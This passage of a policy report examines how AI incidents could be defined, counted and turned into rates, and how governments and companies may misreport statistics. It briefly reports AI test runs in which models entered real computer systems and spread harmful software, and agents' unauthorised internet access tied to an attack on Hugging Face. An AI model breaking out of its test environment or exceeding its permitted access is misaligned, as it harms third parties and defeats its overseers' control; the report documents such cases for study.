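| California | No, according to officials | Almost certainly not |
| New York | Probably not, since the definition is the same | Almost certainly not |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, even if the company denies responsibility |

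The EU's text covers the death more clearly than the break-ins, although the break-ins are probably better evidence of what future models might do. A consumer product regulator and a disaster preparedness agency could reasonably disagree about which matters more.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD published a common format for incident reports in early 2025. To design it, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 more to fill gaps.

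Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system is related to it (for example, as the direct cause, as a contributing factor or through a failure to act)
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity, on a scale of hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster
7. the type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic

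The optional criteria include the date, the country, the name of the AI system, the company behind it and the number of people affected. A report could therefore meet the OECD's minimum without showing when or where the incident happened. Leaving these details optional makes sense if the aim is to encourage the public to send in what they know, but a statistical office would have to make at least the date and country compulsory, which the framework allows national authorities to do.

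It also has no field for exposure. The closest is an optional question about how widely the system is deployed, with answers ranging from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. These categories are too coarse for calculating a rate.

There is little sign that governments have adopted the framework since. The European Commission has published its own template for general-purpose models, and the details California requires overlap with the OECD's seven mandatory criteria mainly in the description. In a 2026 survey of the field, Sidhu and colleagues still considered the lack of standard reporting requirements a significant gap, and proposed another template. The OECD itself is the clearest user. Its monitor's entry on Anthropic has fields for industry, business function, affected stakeholders, harm type and the system's task, all among the 29 criteria.

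### One incident or thousands?

None of these definitions settles how many incidents have occurred when the same thing goes wrong repeatedly. Anthropic's disclosure gives at least four answers:

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Underlying misconfigurations | 1 |
| Incidents, as Anthropic counts them | 3 |
| Test runs in which a model entered a real system | 6 |
| Computer systems affected | At least 17 |

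In one of the three incidents, 15 systems ran harmful software that the model had published. The other two involved at least one system each. The OECD's monitor put all three in a single record, which its definition allows because an incident can be a "series of events". OpenAI likewise describes one incident at Hugging Face, although Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in it.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between countries. For example, a bad update to scan-reading software might cause it to miss tumours in 2,000 patients at 40 hospitals in one country, while in another country three different products each miss a tumour in one patient for unrelated reasons. The second country has three times as many incidents as the first if statisticians count faults, but the first has about 667 times as many if they count patients.

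Counting faults is useful to engineers, because one repair would have prevented all 2,000 missed tumours. But it would be a poor measure of harm, especially as more people came to rely on the same few models, because one fault could then injure more people without changing the count. Counting patients has the opposite weakness, because one widespread fault can make AI systems in general look unreliable. The OECD's product recalls portal handles a similar problem by listing each recall as one entry, however many units people have bought.

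A sensible record would give each fault an identifier, list the separate events it caused, and state how many people each event harmed. Statisticians could then publish totals for faults, events and people harmed. These fields are easy to add to a reporting form but harder to fill in, because somebody has to recognise that a missed tumour in Lyon and another in Osaka have the same cause. The two hospitals may not know that they use the same model, particularly if they bought it as part of different products.

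Statisticians also need a rule for when an incident starts. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised internet access in late May, seven weeks before the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If all of this was one incident and SB 53 had covered it, California's 15-day reporting period could have begun in late May. If the attack was a separate incident, the period would have begun around 20 July. The rule would also determine whether the year's statistics show one incident or two.

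### One definition, several taxonomies

A definition determines which events are counted, and a taxonomy then sorts those events into categories. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can usefully coexist.

Researchers already use several taxonomies to classify AI incidents. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. A framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covers the harm and whether it was tangible. If diagnostic software missed a tumour, analysts using the first might record that the hospital's scanner produced images unlike those in the training data, while analysts using the second might record that a patient's health suffered. The software's manufacturer needs to know the cause, and the health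 ministry needs to know the harm. The AI Incident Database hosts both taxonomies, though nobody has applied either to every entry.

Statisticians can convert figures between taxonomies, but sometimes only in one direction. The OECD separates physical from psychological harm. Suppose another taxonomy combines both in one health category. A country with 60 physical and 40 psychological cases can report 100 health cases, but a country that recorded only the total can't recover the split. Shared terms can also mislead. "Serious incident" is a step on the OECD's severity scale and a legal term in the EU, and their thresholds may differ.

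The case for a single definition is strongest for statistics. If California counts only catastrophes and the OECD counts every copyright infringement, no conversion can make their totals comparable, because California never collected data on the other events. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning countries' reporting systems after they are built would be costly and inefficient.

How broadly a law should define an AI incident depends on the reporting duty it creates. A duty to contact the authorities within 24 hours has to be narrow, or they will receive more reports than they can handle, while a duty to submit a yearly list can be much broader. LawAI wants California's emergency office to be able to add new categories by regulation, since nobody can foresee what the next models will do. That is good for safety but would make the statistics harder to compare over time, because the number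 of incidents would jump every time the office added a category.

Governments could keep different legal triggers and still agree on what to collect for statistics. Each record would state whether harm occurred, what kind, how severe it was and how many people it affected. A statistician could then select the events that met the EU's definition, California's or an earlier one. The shared definition would have to cover every event that any of the laws covers, as well as near misses, and companies would have to report events that no current law requires them to report. SB 53 leaves limited room for a common standard, since California's emergency office can accept reports made under a federal standard in place of those made under its own, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

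## What can incident counts tell us about harm?

The number of AI incidents that a country records in a year depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm somebody reports. A raw count mixes all three, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × recorded share of harm

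Suppose a country's hospitals use software to read scans, and it sometimes misses a tumour:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the software reads | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Missed tumours per million scans | 100 | 80 |
| Missed tumours | 100 | 160 |
| Recorded share | 20% | 25% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

Recorded incidents doubled, even though the software missed 20% fewer tumours per scan. The total number of missed tumours rose by 60%. A patient deciding whether to trust the software needs the rate per scan, and a ministry planning cancer treatment needs the total, but neither can work out the figure they need from the number of recorded incidents. That number would also have doubled if the software and its use had stayed the same and journalists had reported 40% of the cases instead of 20%.

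A count can also fall while harm rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, predicts that public interest in AI will bring in more reports, but that individual failures will get less coverage as AI becomes routine. If the recorded share had fallen to 10% in the second year, the country would have recorded 16 incidents, fewer than the year before, despite 60 more missed tumours.

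### From news story to database entry

The OECD's incident monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to fill in details such as the country and the severity, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor. The OECD gives the output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

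The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. If a man dies after talking to a chatbot, newspapers may cover the death, then his family's lawsuit, then the verdict, and the monitor could record three incidents. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, when it began using language models, and has been relabelling older entries. Until the relabelling is finished, differences between counts from before and after that date may partly reflect the new method.

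The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and human editors, and a small group of people submits most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents by May 2024.

Human editors can recognise duplicates months later, but they still have to decide what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who work on the database, point out that the scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for each family.

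When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases in 2026, the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. The smaller database has the broader definition of an incident, which includes near misses, so the gap must come mainly from how the two collect and group reports.

Editors' interests also affect the count. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that fake videos around an election there had prompted a deliberate search through older local news. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country. The search probably improved the database by recording events that the international press had missed, but it made comparisons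 between countries less reliable.

Readers often miss such warnings. Earlier in 2026, a post on the database's blog called fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) "a default business model". According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a *Guardian* headline four days later cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was "on an industrial scale".

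### Which harms get into the news

Before a harm enters a database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell a reporter or another outsider. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel in which the biases multiply. If 70% of cases of one kind of harm pass each step, about 12% reach the database. If 50% of another kind pass each step, about 1.6% do. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain more than seven times as many cases of the first.

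A shocking answer from an American chatbot has a good chance of being recorded as an incident, because users share it and the company responds publicly. Incident databases are unlikely to include a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Individual applicants may be unable to prove what happened, and the lender may replace the model before anybody identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence on chatbots, which develops slowly and rarely produces an event that a journalist could report.

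Incident counts also depend on the language of the press. Almost all of the AI Incident Database's reports come from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. In another database, AIAAIC, Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of 905 incidents were in the United States and 2% in India. Americans may well have used more AI than Indians, but these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to use and how much to the language of the press.

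### Shares of coverage

The OECD's analysis of its own monitor, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026), describes media coverage rather than harm. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifted between subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' shares of coverage increased, some rose and fell intermittently, and others declined.

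Measuring each theme as a share of all reports removes growth that affects every theme equally, but a falling share doesn't mean that a problem is shrinking. If reports about health rose by half, from 100 to 150, while all reports rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the share about health would fall from 10% to 5%.

The OECD also divides the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. In January 2026, an OECD (2026) presentation reported that the number of incidents was rising but this ratio was stable. By September, according to the OECD monitor's web page, incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. The ratio helps to check whether incident counts are rising only because AI is getting more attention, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of people's exposure to AI. A stock-market boom that doubled the number of stories about AI companies could halve the ratio without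 any reduction in harm.

### Checking the news against compulsory reports

California offers a rare chance to check a news-based count of incidents. Companies that test self-driving cars on its roads must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from 2019 to early 2025.

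The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, whereas the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, though the state had at least one collision in every month. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20.

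Some mismatch was inevitable, because a company has to tell the state about a scraped bumper but a newspaper has little reason to mention it. The database's series also seems to include crashes outside California. Still, nobody could have told from the database alone when collisions in California were becoming more or less common.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cars were driving more rather than becoming more dangerous. Even with good mileage data, however, the evidence for a falling rate is weak because there were very few incidents. Chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

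Most kinds of AI have no measure of use comparable to a car's mileage. For deepfakes, the same researchers estimated exposure from the number of stars that programmers had given to eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it, so the resulting rate reflects interest in the tools more than the number of fakes people made.

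### A question in four parts

The framework by Mengesha and colleagues is meant for this situation, where some evidence exists but nobody has a complete count. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to harm (the opportunity), which harmful event to count (the risk event), and over what period (the timeframe). For the hospital software, the question might be "Among patients whose scans the software reads, how many each year have a tumour that it misses?"

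The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. There are four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several incomplete sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the top of the experts' range is more than 100 times the bottom or they can't agree.

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. The fourth tier matters because a blank cell is easy to mistake for zero. If nobody can estimate how many people an algorithm has wrongly denied a loan, the analyst should say so instead of publishing the three cases that reached the newspapers.

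The two trends together give a category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If an estimate is missing or a trend is too close to flat, the result is "unclassifiable". AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable because attackers don't declare their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones.

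The categories describe the direction of change, not the amount of harm. A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, as in the hospital example, or "receding" while it still affects millions of people. The method also compares only two periods, so it would miss a spike that began and ended within one of them.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study is about conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as a harmful event if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, though most such conversations presumably don't end in injury.

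Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because one entry can describe many harmful events, they also had the model estimate the number of events in each. The estimated total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Nearly all of this increase came from two entries, neither of which described one specific event. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assessed characters on several chatbot platforms; these characters appeared designed to promote harms, including suicide. The other ten entries were six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers provoked bad answers, and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

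OpenAI's number of users who show signs of suicidal thoughts is much closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, since it includes people whom the chatbot answered well. It should not be added to a count of harm.

The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. It returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four people harmed in 2025. General stories aren't unusual in the monitor. The OECD's entry *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), for example, is about a reported rise of nearly 900% in the volume of deepfakes.

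The researchers therefore used the databases only as a lower bound and made their main estimate from usage data. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers used other sources for ChatGPT's user numbers, the American share of those users and ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market, and estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

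OpenAI had also published test results for several models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers took these to mean that ChatGPT answered badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% after that. They assumed that other chatbots had the same rates:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
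| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | almost halved |

They concluded that chatbots had become safer per use even though total harm had increased, and classified the trend as "mitigating" with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability was only 59% for "mitigating", compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

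The absolute figures are less reliable than the direction. OpenAI measured bad answers in especially challenging conversations, so applying those rates to every relevant conversation probably exaggerates the harm. The assumption about other chatbots also matters, because ChatGPT's market share had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If its competitors hadn't improved, the same inputs would give roughly 5.4 million bad conversations in 2025, or about 45% of the total. The rate would still have fallen, but harm would have more than doubled.

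An average can also hide that things are getting worse for one group. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps such as Character.AI. OpenAI's figures may be a poor guide to these apps, which are designed to be agreeable. If the companies published data on teenagers, it might show a different trend.

### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

Airlines and airports log every commercial flight, so regulators have reliable denominators for calculating accidents per million departures or per flight hour. The accident count is also nearly complete, because an airliner crash is hard to hide and international rules generally require an investigation.

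Near misses are much easier to hide. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report them confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. This encourages reporting, but nobody knows what share of near misses are reported. Safety experts therefore use the reports to learn what goes wrong, not to measure how often it happens. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of this system.

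Even with perfect data, the choice of denominator can change which service looks safer. If one airline makes a million one-hour flights and another makes 100,000 ten-hour flights, and each has one accident, their rates per hour are the same, but the second airline's rate per departure is ten times as high. Departures are usually the fairer choice because most accidents happen around take-off and landing. The choice is less obvious for chatbots. Some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, so an app with a few very long conversations could look worse if harm is measured per conversation rather than per message.

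Drug regulators face a situation closer to the one in AI. They can use sales and prescriptions to estimate how many patients take a medicine, but those figures don't show who actually took it. Most side effects are never reported to regulators. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

Drug regulators partly get around this by comparing reports with each other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. That is 5% of reports for the new drug and 1% for the others, a ratio of five. Regulators can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people took each drug, and under-reporting cancels out if it affects all of a drug's side effects equally. But if a lawsuit prompted 50 more reports of liver damage from the new drug, the ratio would rise to 9.5 even though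 the drug hadn't changed.

A high ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate. Researchers can then calculate a proper rate from insurance claims or medical records, which include patients who took the drug without any problem.

AI regulators could use the same two steps. If self-harm made up a far larger share of complaints about one companion app than of complaints about its rivals, they could demand that company's usage records. They would first need many more reports, because the AI Incident Database's entry numbers had reached only 1697 by September 2026, and those entries cover every kind of AI. Press interest in particular companies would also distort the shares.

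### What companies would have to release

Countries already have rough figures for AI use. The share of firms using AI across the OECD rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, and a third of individuals used generative AI in 2025, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*. These figures are too crude for calculating an incident rate, because a firm that asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as one that uses AI to process a million insurance claims.

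To compare countries' rates for chatbots and self-harm, statisticians would need each company to release the following for the same months, by the users' country:

- the number of users, conversations and messages for each product, with adults and minors separate
- the number of conversations in which a user raised suicide or self-harm
- the number of those in which the chatbot responded badly, under a definition that all the companies share
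- the model versions that answered
- how the company found these conversations, and how often its method is wrong in each language

Companies that look harder for incidents find more of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists this as a bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose. Suppose companies record 40 bad conversations out of 20 million relevant ones in country A, and 10 out of 2 million in country B. B's rate appears to be two and a half times A's. But if the companies detect half of the bad conversations in A's language and a tenth of those in B's, the true numbers are 80 and 100, and B's rate is more than twelve times A's.

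Companies could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. If one conversation in a thousand concerned self-harm, a random sample of a million would contain about 1,000 of them. If the chatbot had responded badly in 80 of those, the true share of self-harm conversations with bad responses would probably be between 6% and 10%. People who speak each language would still have to check some of the AI graders' classifications, since the graders' accuracy varies between languages.

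The developer of a model often can't supply the usage figures needed to turn incident counts into rates. For example, a hospital knows how many scans its software read, but the developer of the underlying model may not know that the hospital uses it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends getting usage data from the organisations that use the systems. Nobody has complete usage records for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers.

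Company records would also be of limited help in measuring fraud. A voice-cloning firm could report how many clips its customers made, but it wouldn't know how many criminals used to deceive people. For harms that are common or private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys. If statistical offices in two countries asked the same questions about scam calls, they could compare how many people had received one and how many had lost money, including victims who never told the police or a newspaper.

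## What happens when those measured have a stake in the figures?

Companies and governments would supply most of the data for AI statistics, and many would prefer figures that were too high or too low. Governments have faced the same temptation for decades when reporting their own growth, deficits and inflation, and economists have found ways to check some of these reports.

### Economic growth seen from space

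Places become brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites can record the light without any government's help. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used this to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the study covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. It measured autocracy using political freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation.

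Countries use different amounts of light for the same output, so Martinez compared changes instead of levels. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect

Here a is roughly the percentage by which GDP rises when lights grow by 1% in a country that scores zero for autocracy. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects all countries at once, such as a new satellite. If all governments report honestly and growth produces light in the same way everywhere, c should be zero. Martinez found a positive c, so the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies.

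The study estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so they report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52% over 21 years would appear to have grown by 75%. Official figures put only five democracies among the period's 20 fastest-growing countries, but the corrected figures put ten there, as Martinez explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022).

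Martinez reports that the gap widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate. This is his main reply to the objection that autocracies might grow in ways that produce less light. In a 2018 draft of the study, he found a larger gap in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among low-income countries that had been eligible for the World Bank's grants and subsidised loans, the gap appeared only once they had become too rich to qualify and no longer benefited from looking poor.

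The draft also split GDP into its parts. The gap appeared in investment and government spending but not in household consumption, exports or imports. Trading partners keep their own records of exports and imports, and household surveys provide some check on consumption, but often only the government knows what it has spent. The same pattern might appear if autocracies really did rely more on public investment as they grew, but Martinez tested for changes in the composition of GDP and found that they didn't explain the gap.

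Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, object to assuming that light and GDP move together in the same way in every country, because latitude, access to electricity and lighting habits differ. They let the relationship vary by country and got much smaller estimates of manipulation. But their method would miss a constant exaggeration. If a government multiplied its growth by 1.35 every year, the inflated figures would become part of that country's normal relationship between light and GDP. Chan and colleagues also found signs of manipulation in democracies, where overstating growth by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people intending to vote for the government.

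More generally, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) show in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* that the relationship between lights and GDP varies by place, period and satellite. In the United States, lights have been dimming while GDP has grown. The older satellites, which Martinez used, also drifted in their orbits and had no common calibration. Such random errors make the link with GDP look weaker than it is. If the data were noisier for democracies than for autocracies, autocracies would therefore seem to exaggerate even if none did. Regan and colleagues (2025) have compiled a corrected series for 1992–2023, which would allow a better test.

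The evidence that autocracies exaggerate is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. In a draft that used fewer countries and years than the published paper, Martinez put the overstatement at 15–30% in the most authoritarian regimes. The draft and published estimates are both averages, so neither can show that a particular government lied.

### Greece, Argentina and the World Bank

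In April 2009 Greece reported a budget deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted it. In October, after an election, Greece revised this to 7.7%. It also raised its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%, according to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010). The 2008 revision is better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over, while part of the 2009 increase reflected the economic crisis and election-year spending. By April 2010 the figure for 2009 was 13.6%, and an EU official told MNI (2010) that it still left out swaps arranged by Goldman Sachs to conceal debt. Eurostat published a figure of 15.4% that November. By then lenders had lost confidence in Greece, and it had needed a €110 billion rescue from the EU and the IMF.

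The Commission found that Greek offices had sent incorrect data, sometimes by telephone and without written records, and that the statistical office wasn't independent of the finance ministry. Eurostat had already visited ten times since 2004 and published five formal reservations about Greek data.

Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF statistician, took over the new Greek statistical agency in August 2010 and corrected the country's deficit figures. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit. According to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), the courts dismissed that charge for a third time in 2019. But they gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the corrected figures to Eurostat without asking the agency's board to approve them, though European rules make the chief statistician solely responsible for such figures. Greece's supreme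 court annulled the conviction only in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). Statisticians elsewhere could reasonably conclude that correcting a government's figures is dangerous.

Argentina's government removed the official in charge of its consumer price index in 2007. Chan and colleagues note that by 2011 official inflation was around 10%, while independent sources put it at 25% or more. The low official figure saved the government money, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. Over five years, a 100-peso debt linked to prices would grow to 161 pesos at 10% inflation and to 305 pesos at 25%, so bondholders would lose almost half of what they were owed. The government also fined economists who published their own estimates. In February 2013 the IMF censured Argentina,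 the first time it had censured a member over inaccurate data. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

The World Bank's Doing Business index failed in a different way, because the pressure affected the organisation that compiled it. The index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments advertised their positions to investors. A law firm's investigation for the Bank reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The Bank abolished the index. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and head of the IMF by 2021, rejected the findings about her role, and the IMF's board kept her in post.

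### Who would gain from wrong figures on AI

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Figures on AI already influence investments and export licences. The table below is inferred from the parties' interests and doesn't describe what any of them has done.

| | Computing capacity | Capabilities | Incidents |
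|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Overstate to attract investors or meet a target; understate to hide military or smuggled chips | Overstate for prestige; understate to avoid foreign controls | Understate to seem competent |
| AI companies | Overstate to investors; understate near a legal threshold | Overstate to customers; understate dangerous skills that would bring legal duties | Understate to avoid lawsuits |
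| Chip sellers | Overstate total sales; understate sales that reach banned buyers | Overstate what Chinese models can do, to argue that export controls have failed | Little direct stake |
| Regulators | Understate smuggling, to show that controls work | Overstate danger when asking for powers; understate it after approving a model | Overstate before new rules, understate afterwards |

The same party often has reasons both to overstate and to understate its capacity. A company might describe a cluster to investors by its planned size and to a regulator by the number of chips currently running. Both statements could be true, but a statistician who collected only one would get a misleading figure.

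AI companies' record of presenting their own results too favourably is clearest on capabilities. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 model with a high score on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released to the public. DeepSeek's favourable results for V4 Pro may be a milder case, or may mostly reflect a different choice of benchmarks from CAISI's.

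Companies can also make an accurate figure misleading by choosing what it covers. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, and stated in its technical paper that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the number as the whole cost of building the model. If a statistical form asked for "training cost" without listing what to include, even honest companies would give answers that could not be compared.

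There is less evidence about incidents. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face attack but not the RubyGems episode, which could reflect an honest reading of an unclear law. Still, a company that reports fewer incidents faces fewer questions, and Anthropic had break-ins to disclose only because it searched its old test runs.

Total sales are the hardest figure for chip sellers to falsify, because auditors check them and investors can sue. The breakdown of those sales is easier to distort. In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle an American regulator's charge that it had failed to tell investors how much of its gaming business's growth came from cryptocurrency miners. It neither admitted nor denied the charge. The total revenue was not in dispute, but investors had a misleading picture of who was buying the chips. Statistics on who uses AI chips, and where, would depend on the same kind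 of breakdown. Nvidia's assurance about Megaspeed's missing chips also included no figure that outsiders could check.

Governments and regulators have a stake in their own estimates. The US Commerce Department, which runs export controls on AI chips, put Huawei's 2025 output at a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. A low figure makes the controls look effective, but the department may simply have counted a narrower set of chips. In China, provincial officials exaggerate the growth they report to the national government, according to research that Martinez cites. National totals for computing power might be exaggerated too if Beijing judges provinces by whether they meet its targets. This is an inference that no study seems to have tested.

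The closest precedent for AI incident statistics is crime statistics, since the police are responsible for both reducing crime and counting it. Chan and colleagues mention a British police force, in Derbyshire, that fudged its crime statistics. An AI regulator would be in much the same position if it received incident reports, decided which ones qualified and then published the total as a measure of its own success.

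### Thresholds change what gets reported

A company whose model is far above a legal threshold gains little by slightly understating its figure, but if the model is just above the threshold, a small reduction can remove a whole set of duties. The World Bank's income limit for cheap loans has had a similar effect. Martinez cites research that found signs of manipulated national income figures around that limit in countries that depended heavily on aid.

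A hypothetical developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 0.2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data and fine-tune the result. The total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the first step alone does not. The European Commission's guidelines also count the other steps, so leaving them out would be a breach. However, the regulator would need the developer's internal records to detect it. No regulator appears to have caught a company doing this so far.

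Companies can also stay below a threshold legitimately by changing what they build. In 2022, when the United States restricted chips that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, Nvidia made the A800 for China, which was almost the same as its A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Measured by export licences, China's purchases would have fallen much further than its computing power. The EU's reporting rules for data centres could have a similar effect, since an operator that has to report 1,470 kilowatts of computing equipment at a single site would not have to report it if it were split equally between three sites of 490 kilowatts.

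A sudden cluster of models at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the reporting threshold, would help a regulator decide where to look for misreporting. It couldn't identify a dishonest company, because some developers will have deliberately stopped there. This test needs data from both sides of the threshold. If the law requires reports only above it, nobody will collect data on the models in the cluster.

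Setting the reporting threshold well below the threshold for expensive duties would therefore help. If developers had to report training compute from 10²⁴ operations but faced stricter safety duties only from 10²⁵, a firm would gain much less by not reporting. A firm close to 10²⁵ would still have a reason to understate its figure.

Thresholds don't explain all of the secrecy about training compute. In March 2023, before the EU had adopted any threshold, OpenAI declined to publish the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

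### Who writes the definitions

A government that can influence how AI computing capacity is defined may not need to falsify anything. China's share of the world's capacity is about twice as large in gigawatts as in H100-equivalents, so a government that wanted China to look weak would prefer H100-equivalents. Governments could be similarly tempted to pick the method that suits them when deciding whether to count chips by location or by the user's ultimate parent company.

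China belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of government testing institutes, so it has no vote in two of the bodies doing most to settle such questions. Both may well choose sensible definitions, but Chinese officials could reasonably ask why the unit should be an American chip, why a benchmark should be in English, or why an American agency should hold the secret test questions. They could also develop their own standard, perhaps through the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in July 2025.

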